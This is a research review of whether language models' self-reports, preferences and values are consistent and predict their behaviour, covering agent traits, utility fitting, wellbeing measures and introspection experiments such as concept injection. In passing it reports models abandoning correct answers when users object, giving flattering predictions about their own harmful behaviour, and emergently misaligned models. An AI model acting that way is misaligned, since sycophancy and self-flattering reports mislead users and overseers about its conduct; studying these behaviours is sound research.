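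With only 25 models, the results for single factors are very uncertain. The true correlation for verbosity could be anywhere from -0.18 to 0.70, and a study would need about 50 models to detect a correlation of 0.40 reliably. Several models also come from the same developer and share training methods, so the sample is effectively smaller than 25. Both halves of the factor analysis used the same models, so their agreement shows that the models' answers are stable, but another 25 models might produce different factors.

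### More specific questions

Personality questionnaires are also very broad. Psychologists can better predict a particular action by asking people whether they intend to do it in a particular situation, an approach based on the theory of planned behaviour. In people, the correlation between such intentions and behaviour is about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tried this approach with 11 models, using tasks similar to those in the earlier study. For the card game, for example, the researchers asked whether the models intended to turn cards over carefully in that game, rather than whether they were cautious in general.

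| Behaviour | Correlation within one conversation | Correlation across separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | -0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | -0.59 | -0.66 |

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation for the first three behaviours averaged 0.40, close to the human figure. Under the same conditions, the best Big Five trait for each of these behaviours reached no more than 0.07. The 0.40 average is the most favourable result for self-reports, but it depends heavily on the shared conversation.

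For sycophancy, the correlation vanished when the researchers used separate conversations. The models' answers stayed fairly similar across the two arrangements (0.59), but their behaviour did not (-0.02). Answering the questions had apparently changed how the models behaved later in the same conversation, so a correlation found within one conversation doesn't show that models usually behave as they describe themselves.

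Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive link overall between how they described themselves and how they behaved across separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the best performer in the earlier study, the link fell from 0.72 to -0.14. Giving the models one of 30 characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but it didn't restore the link in any of the other nine models.

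The honesty results are the best evidence that a self-report can reflect a lasting tendency, although only some models showed the link. The stereotyping result is harder to interpret. In runs where a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to give more stereotyped answers. The researchers count this as supporting the theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. However, they put the usual human correlation between stated and measured bias at 0.15 to 0.25, so a correlation of about -0.6 is not typical of humans.

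Models' answers don't always predict their behaviour, even when the questions closely match the situations tested. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly each model agreed with various statements to the choices it made in scenarios built around them. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits stronger agreement generally went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

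### Knowledge of oneself or of AI assistants?

Some studies do find agreement between models' behaviour and their separate self-reports. In *AgentHabit* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about 23 aspects of their behaviour on everyday tasks, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements. In 50.9% of their answers, they picked the behaviour they showed most often, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But if most assistants behave alike, a model can do better than chance by describing a typical assistant, without knowing anything specific to itself.

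*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models behave as they describe themselves, using nine evaluations and 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject, and asked the model to predict these rates. The correlation between the predicted and actual rates shows whether the model can tell which subjects it is most likely to give way on, but not whether it knows how it compares with other models.

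When the models had only a description of each situation, their predictions about themselves correlated 0.04 with their behaviour, and their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated 0.16. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlations rose to 0.24 and 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's behaviour, at 0.35. Any agreement between self-description and behaviour therefore came mostly from knowing how AI assistants behave in general.

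The fairest test of self-knowledge uses behaviours that differ greatly between models, because where all models behave alike, there is little to know about any one in particular. On two agent evaluations of such behaviours, a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour better than its answers about AI in general, with correlations of 0.11 against -0.09 and 0.22 against 0.02. But other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21, so even these evaluations show no sign of special self-knowledge.

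Asking models about themselves consistently made their answers more flattering. Models predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the evaluation of giving way to users, Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, so its answers could not be used to tell the subjects apart. The newest models predicted their own behaviour no better than the smaller ones did.

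### Traits in the behaviour of agents

Models could still have personalities that they describe badly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured 20 tendencies in nine models as they made decisions, gave advice and carried out tasks. A model's profile in one setting correlated 0.76 on average with its profile in another, though some correlations were as low as 0.37. Questionnaire scores for the same tendencies differed from behaviour by an average of 22.7 percentage points. Some of the errors were unflattering, as models often overstated how likely they were to act rashly when upset.

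Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for traits in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. They did not decide in advance which traits to look for. They collected 345,667 public records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, which covered 80 models and 12 kinds of task, including software engineering and web browsing.

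They began with 318 measurements, some of an agent's actions, such as how often a plan followed a reflection, and others of its wording, such as how often it wrote "we". They adjusted these for the task and for the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They then kept the 79 that were stable within a task, fairly consistent across tasks and different enough between models. Separate factor analyses of actions and wording produced six factors.

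| Factor | What a high-scoring agent does | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | 43% of actions |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | 35% of actions |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences rather than terse notes | 28% of wording |
| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader, using words such as "we", "you" and "please" | 19% of wording |
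| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful remarks such as "Great" | 17% of wording |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | 7% of wording |

The two action factors together explained 78% of the variance in the action measurements, and the four wording factors explained 71% of the variance in the wording measurements. These percentages are high partly because many of the measurements overlap. For example, several track how often planning follows some other kind of step. The percentages also cover only the measurements that passed the researchers' tests, about a quarter of the original set.

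Zhao and colleagues then repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. The two action factors reappeared every time, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.97. The wording factors were less stable, and only six of the 12 repetitions produced exactly four of them. The absolutist factor disappeared in one repetition and was barely recognisable in another, with a coefficient of 0.61.

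The action factors have a different weakness, which is that they depend on an AI model's labels. The model labelled every step as planning, reasoning, executing and so on, and its labels often differed from a person's. On the 56 steps that both labelled, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 overall and only 0.22 for planning. Random mistakes would make a factor harder to find, so they can't easily explain such stable results. But if the model tends to label a step as planning only when the agent announces a plan in certain phrases, the planful factor partly measures writing style.

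Planfulness is the factor that most resembles a human trait, since conscientious people also decide what to do before they do it. Planful agents also did better at their tasks (r = 0.38), much as industrious people tend to do better on mental tests, although conscientiousness as a whole isn't linked to doing better on those tests. But newer models tended to be more planful (r = 0.42), and they may have succeeded more often for other reasons.

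Some of the other names are misleading. Agents labeled "responsible" use polite and cooperative language, which is closer to agreeableness than to taking responsibility, and "talkative" describes the form of an agent's sentences, not how many it writes. Absolutism has no counterpart among the Big Five.

Self-reports barely predicted these factors either. Zhao and colleagues matched four of the six with Big Five traits, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Planfulness correlated 0.12 with self-reported conscientiousness, energy 0.07 with extraversion, and responsibility -0.20 with agreeableness. They put the typical correlation between matched traits and behaviours in people at about 0.30. Their reported significance levels imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores. With a sample of that size, the results for planfulness and energy are just compatible with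 a true correlation of 0.30, but the result for responsibility is not.

The study can't show whether planful agents also tend to be deliberate, because its method forces factors within each group to be uncorrelated. Some factors did shift together over time, however, with newer models more planful but less responsible (a correlation of -0.68 with release date) and less energetic (-0.53). Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers now train agents in ways that reward terse, planned work over friendly conversation. If so, planning goes with brusqueness in these models because of how they were trained, and different training could produce an agent that is both planful and polite.

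## Do consistent preferences come with reasoning ability?

Language models that do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning usually also make more consistent choices. But consistent choices are only part of having desires, and there is much less evidence that more capable models' preferences stay the same when questions are reworded, or that those preferences affect what the models do.

### What would make a choice a desire?

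If a model always picks the first of two options, we wouldn't say it wants the first option. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. For desires to explain a model's choices, the choices should be consistent enough for a single set of desires to account for them. They should also stay the same when only the wording changes, and the preferences behind them should influence what the model does.

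Agents that use tools are the strongest candidates for having beliefs and desires. A coding agent breaks a goal into smaller ones, runs tests and changes its plan when something fails, which is easy to describe in those terms. Goldstein and Levinstein still leave open whether such agents have beliefs and desires, because users set the agents' goals and each session starts without memories of the last. An agent's behaviour may also come from a patchwork of training and instructions with no overall goal.

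In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) are more confident about language agents, which store their observations, goals and plans as text and use a language model to decide what to do next. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of such agents. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like. According to interpretationism and definitions like Stalnaker's, this agent has desires.

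Other theories are harder to satisfy. The hedonic theory holds that wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so an agent without conscious experience would want nothing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that belief partly consists in dispositions to have certain experiences, which would make an unconscious agent a borderline believer at best. Representationalists think that wanting something requires an internal state that represents the goal and plays the right role in producing behaviour. Researchers can look for such states in a language model, but Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that these states guide behaviour consistently enough across prompts.

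Even if Smallville's residents have desires, their desires and their reasoning have different sources. GPT-3.5 Turbo does the reasoning for every resident, while a short text supplies each one's goals. Deleting the line about the party would presumably remove the desire and leave the reasoning unchanged.

### Fitting choices to a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent preferences when the prompt doesn't give them a goal. They used 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The models had to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and calculated how often the model chose each outcome.

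They then looked for utilities, numbers that measure how much a model prefers each outcome, that would reproduce these choices. In their method, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Suppose a model's average utilities are 2 for a horse, 1 for a kayak and 0 for a parrot, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, so the model chooses the horse over the kayak with probability Φ(1), or 84%. The table compares this model with one whose preferences are circular.

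| Choice | Transitive model | Intransitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 84% | 84% |
| Kayak over parrot | 84% | 84% |
| Horse over parrot | 98% | 16% |

The second model usually prefers the horse to the kayak, the kayak to the parrot and the parrot to the horse. No utilities can reproduce these preferences, because any ranking of the three gets at least one pair wrong. A trader could exploit the model by repeatedly swapping its parrot for a kayak, the kayak for a horse and the horse for a parrot, charging a small fee each time.

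One way to score consistency is to sample a choice for each pair in a group of three and check whether the choices form a cycle. They do about 4% of the time for the first model and 60% for the second. A model that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. Another way is to measure how accurately the fitted utilities predict held-out choices.

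Both scores improved with general ability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1% of the time. More capable models also handled uncertainty more consistently. A consistent model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average of its utilities for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The error in such comparisons correlated at about -0.68 with MMLU scores. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

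However, the cycle score measures decisiveness as well as consistency. A model indifferent between the three gifts would choose each gift in a pair half the time and so produce cycles 25% of the time, although indifference is not incoherent. Larger models were also more decisive, so some of the fall in cycles may come from stronger preferences rather than better-organised ones.

GPT-4o sometimes chose "A" regardless of which option had that label. It did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always choosing "A". The results would look the same if GPT-4o had a bias towards "A" that outweighed its weak preferences but not its strong ones. In either case, averaging the results over both orders of the options removes the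 effect, much as a balanced questionnaire cancels a tendency to agree.

Larger models and longer training may improve everything at once, which could explain the link between consistent preferences and ability as well as the general factor in reasoning tests. Larger models' utilities were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. Perhaps abler models have learned more about how people rank outcomes. The researchers also had a model play politicians and fitted utilities for each one. Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's but only 0.13 with Donald Trump's. If a model can produce an organised set of preferences for a character, consistent choices are weak evidence that the preferences are its own.

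### Why do other studies find unstable preferences?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is fairly low, because averages for whole countries vary less than individuals do. The researchers also did not test how much people's answers shift when the format changes.

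In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Telling a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

Mazeika and colleagues had also tested rewording. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels and put long records of programming work before them. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these versions.

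Both sets of results can be right, partly because Khan and colleagues measured how much answers changed, whereas Mazeika and colleagues measured whether the ranking stayed the same. If reversing a scale makes every answer 0.2 higher, the answers have changed but the correlation between the two versions is still 1. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options, which removes one of the main sources of instability before the comparison.

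The range of options matters as well. If rewording adds a random error to each utility, then:

correlation between wordings = variance of utilities / (variance of utilities + variance of errors)

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. For outcomes as different as receiving $10 and an asteroid impact, the utilities might have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation would be 1 / 1.09, or about 0.92. For cover letters that differ only in tone, the utilities might have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation would fall to 0.5. A model could therefore be equally sensitive to wording in both studies but look stable only in the one with more varied outcomes.

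The two groups disagree most directly about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to estimate how it trades off lives in different countries, and reported that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

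Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the method creates the preference. But a forced choice can also reveal a slight leaning that a neutral option lets a respondent hide, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. Still, a leaning that disappears whenever the model can answer that it is indifferent would be a poor basis for predicting its behavior. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a more informative design. It lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" and reports how often they do, separately from the ranking.

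### Choices with consequences

Stated preferences are what a system says it would choose, and revealed preferences are what it does choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same pair of lengths, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The difference is hard to explain as a result of training, since developers want models to do tedious work. But a longer list of conversions also gives more chances to make a mistake, so the models may have been avoiding errors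 rather than tedium.

In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most were real questions from the website Quora. A language model wrote the rest, which were meant to elicit the kind of text models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly every model liked these best. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure, although the models might simply favour questions that lead to the text they are most likely to write. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The researchers estimate that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

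More capable models again had more consistent preferences. The probability of a cycle among the questions correlated at -0.67 with an index of general ability, and the strength of preferences correlated at 0.51. However, some weaker models strongly favored options in one position, which produces cycles when the options are in random order. Without the six most biased models, the correlation for cycles was -0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, which used tasks from various occupations, the correlation without the most biased models was only -0.25 and also not significant.

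Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that form cycles are incoherent whatever the cause. But a habit of picking the first option isn't a desire, so the results that exclude models with this bias are better evidence about whether reasoning comes with better-organised desires. Those results support a link for questions but leave it uncertain for occupational tasks.

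Having to do the chosen task makes these choices more informative than answers about hypothetical options, but it deters only a system that would rather not do the work. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) had models state their preferences, then move around a virtual environment and choose between alternatives, some of which carried explicit costs or rewards. A post announcing the study, *new experimental paper on llm welfare*, reported that the different measures supported one another to a notable degree.

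*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models how much worse one medical error was than another, such as missing a condition compared with raising a false alarm, and also estimated this ratio from the models' decisions. All the models gave exaggerated ratios when asked. Stating the probability of the condition in the prompt also changed the ratio that their decisions implied, so even revealed preferences depended on how the researchers presented the case.

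*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' general principles with their choices in concrete situations, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues object that these situations were also hypothetical, so both halves of the comparison measured stated preferences. They also cite an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman in which offering models outcomes they had said they preferred did not reliably improve their performance. We would doubt a person's claim to want something if they worked no harder to get it, but a model may already be doing its best or may not expect to receive the reward.

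### Reports of happiness

If a model has desires, different ways of measuring what it likes should give similar answers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that such measures agree more in larger models. According to Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the researchers showed each model pairs of conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. They also asked it to rate its happiness after each conversation from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47.

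The most direct evidence of a shared cause comes from changing one measure and checking whether another changes too. The Center for AI Safety used forced choices to develop texts and images that models strongly preferred. These texts and images also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and made their replies more positive, although the researchers had not optimised them for either effect.

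Williams argues that such tests do not separate pleasure from preferences, judgements about what is good, or role-play. A model could read a conversation, work out how a helpful assistant would feel about it, and give the same answer by both methods. Larger models are better at this, so the measures would agree more in larger models even if none of them felt or wanted anything. The ratings may also depend on presentation. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing only a description shifted the self-reports of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

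The happiness ratings only partly match the choices that Wang and colleagues recorded. Tedious tasks did poorly in both studies. But conversations with a user in crisis scored -1.34 on the Center for AI Safety's scale, where zero separates good experiences from bad ones, while Wang and colleagues' models preferred questions from users who seemed distressed. The studies used different prompts, so this isn't a clear contradiction. People's choices can also differ from what makes them happy, and a nurse may choose to help a distressed patient without enjoying it. A model whose choices always matched its happiness ratings would be less humanlike in this respect.

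### Do values go together as they do in people?

Preferences between particular outcomes may reflect more general values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten, which *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) lists as power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values close together. Stimulation is next to self-direction, for example, and roughly opposite security. People who care more than most about one value tend to care more about its neighbours and less about the values across the circle.

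Models' average answers show a clear order of priorities. Ye and colleagues cite several studies, including *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) by Naama Rozen and colleagues, in which models favoured universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement. However, an average ranking doesn't show whether values vary together. Ye and colleagues also note that the values in questionnaire answers often differ from those in open-ended conversations.

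*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five value factors from language models' own text and correlated them with the models' scores on Schwartz's values, which provides evidence about how values vary together.

| Schwartz value | Correlation with the risk-taking factor | Correlation with the social responsibility factor |
|---|---|---|
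| Self-direction | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Hedonism | 0.49 | -0.30 |
| Achievement | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Power | 0.16 | -0.35 |
| Security | -0.78 | 0.32 |
| Conformity | -0.72 | -0.12 |
| Tradition | -0.57 | 0.19 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.65 |

The risk-taking factor divides the values much as the circle does, with self-direction and stimulation at one end and security, conformity and tradition at the other. The values' correlations with this factor limit how they can correlate with each other. Security and conformity must correlate at 0.12 or more, and security and self-direction at no more than 0.04. A habit of giving high ratings can't easily explain this pattern, since it would push all the correlations in the same direction.

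The results are less clear for the other half of the circle. Benevolence and power are opposites in Schwartz's theory, and here they correlate in opposite directions with social responsibility. But achievement, which is next to power on the circle, is unrelated to that factor. Another of the new factors, rationality, correlates only weakly with every Schwartz value.

Even when values vary together as they do in people, they may not produce consistent choices. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) gave models moral dilemmas in which values conflicted. Several models, including GPT-4o, chose tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time. With equal variances, the utility formula predicts that they would choose tradition over stimulation about 91% of the time, but they did so only 50% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models respond to details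 of each dilemma, such as whether a stimulating option also looks like freedom or rebellion, rather than applying a general ranking of values. A model could therefore rank 500 fixed outcomes consistently without a consistent ranking of values behind its choices.

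## Does self-knowledge come with reasoning ability?

More capable language models tend to make more consistent choices, but there is much less evidence that they have better self-knowledge. Newer models are better at naming the company that made them and at predicting how AI assistants in general behave. But on tests that require knowledge specific to the model being tested, scores depend more on the kind of question and the model's post-training than on its reasoning ability.

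A self-model has several parts, and a system could have some without the others. It may know what it is, predict what it will do, be aware of habits it picked up in training, or notice what is currently happening inside it. In each case, it might answer questions about itself correctly using only general knowledge. Researchers therefore look for what philosophers call privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes as the special relationship people have with their own mental states. A person with a headache knows about it directly, while a doctor has to ask or look for signs. The usual test for a language model is to see whether another model does equally well when given the same evidence.

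### Knowing what one is

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of tasks that test what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Lindsey (2026) summarises some of the results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when two rules fitted a situation equally well, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would follow.

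In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models that reason before answering identified themselves better than models that don't. Four reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though never the exact model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answer without reasoning first, showed no clear knowledge of their identity and were especially easy to confuse about whether they were Claude.

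Here self-knowledge seems to improve with reasoning, although the reasoning models were also newer. But a model can learn its name from its training data or system prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as an example of a fact that a model is unlikely to know by introspection.

Models do much worse when nobody has told them the answer. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models tried to identify which of ten models had written a text. Their accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance, and only four or five ever named themselves as the author. When asked only whether they had written the text, most models scored below the 90% they would have gotten by always saying no.

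Models answer differently enough to be told apart. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, identified 25 models with 99% accuracy from their answers to ten multiple-choice questions. When asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue and DeepSeek V4 Flash always chose red. However, the researchers had records of how each model usually answers, and a model doesn't normally have such records of itself.

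### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such examples about itself, then trained a different model on the same facts about the first. Both models had the same evidence, so the first should have had no consistent advantage in predicting itself unless it had privileged access to itself.

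On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%), so the advantage in self-prediction can't be explained by one model being more capable. Without training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point, which the researchers suspect is due to its weaker general ability.

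The researchers then trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary prompts more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without teaching it how its behaviour had changed. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept describing the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. While processing the question, a model would work out its answer and then read off the second letter. This would explain why self-prediction failed for longer outputs. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of a response. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?".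 Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

Similarity could also explain the successes. Lindsey describes an argument by Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Someone might similarly predict an identical twin better than a stranger could, without access to the twin's thoughts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues also compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences, and found that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

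Results from 2026 are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how their own behaviour would change if a prompt were different. Training improved their judgements considerably, but each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well when given the same data. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion: on its new benchmark, leading models showed privileged access to how they tend to respond.

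The most recent large study found no such advantage. Blandfort and Pawar, who found that models mostly describe AI assistants in general, also gave models records of their own past behaviour. The models' predictions of what they would do in new situations correlated 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions, made from the same records as an outside analyst, correlated 0.28. Letting models reason before answering improved some predictions, but predictions about AI in general improved just as much. The newest models had no clear advantage over smaller ones, but a modest benefit of ability is still possible because the plausible range for the difference was -0.12 to 0.17.

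Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can predict its own behaviour when it can compute the answer while responding, as it can with the second letter of its next word. But they think it can't reliably predict how often it gives in to users, because that is a pattern across many conversations and the model never computes it in any one of them. They also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour, which made some narrow predictions more accurate. The training changed the behaviour too, however, so the models were partly describing how they behaved before training.

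### Awareness of trained habits

Models can describe newly acquired tendencies, which is surprising if they cannot identify their general ones. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions, then asked them how they would describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. Lindsey reports that the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

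General knowledge of AI assistants can't explain this result, because the training changed only one model's habits. The explanation may still be simple. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of awareness with a very small change to a model's weights. They reproduced nearly all of the training's effect on behaviour by adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. A pattern that makes a model more likely to choose risky options may also make it more likely to use words about risk, so the model could describe itself correctly without examining its choices.

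That explanation works less well for an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options by giving each feature a randomly chosen weight. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately, although they had not seen their own choices. A general pull towards certain words would not lead them to report the right weight for each feature. However, the models might have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training, in which case they did not need to observe their own decision-making.

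Models' self-descriptions can also change when their behavior changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become broadly harmful through training described themselves as more harmful. After researchers retrained them to behave better, they described themselves as less harmful.

These findings are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's. In these experiments, researchers gave a model one strong habit and asked about it directly, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about many existing tendencies that varied across situations. Such a small change to the weights is enough to make a model aware of a habit, so this awareness probably doesn't require much reasoning ability. It seems to depend mainly on how the model represents the habit.

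### Noticing an inserted concept

To find out whether a model can detect its own internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, solved this problem by creating them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. He recorded a model's activations when the prompt was about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference, which represents the concept, while the model was answering an unrelated question:

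new activations = original activations + strength × concept vector

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to report noticing one before it mentioned the concept, and it had to name the concept correctly. If it had started talking about bread first, it might have inferred from its own text that something was wrong.

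At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to notice one. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its success.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The models seem to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

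Some of the models' reports were clearly false. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and injection strength where this problem was small, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of its detection is real.

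Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. The effect did not replicate in Qwen2.5-72B, which almost never reported an injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did detect injections, but they also often reported one when the researchers left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

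This result shows that the models can't tell where an anomaly comes from. They may still detect something internal, because the text on ordinary injection trials contains nothing unusual for them to notice. Similarly, a person can be right about being dizzy without knowing whether the cause is wine or an ear infection. Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests require privileged access, but they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own state as a state. A simple alarm that goes off whenever activations become too large would detect many injections without such a representation.

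Other apparent successes do not require privileged access. In one line of research, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better. Another study had reported that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its output. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested this by showing other models the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the other models could infer the temperature equally well. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature regardless of the actual setting.

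### Ability or post-training?

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, were also the best at detecting injected concepts. Among the other Claude models, performance was not strongly related to ability. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a clearer trend among three of Google's open Gemma 4 models. On a test of comparing injection strengths, accuracy rose from about 85% in the smallest model to 90% and 95% in the larger two.

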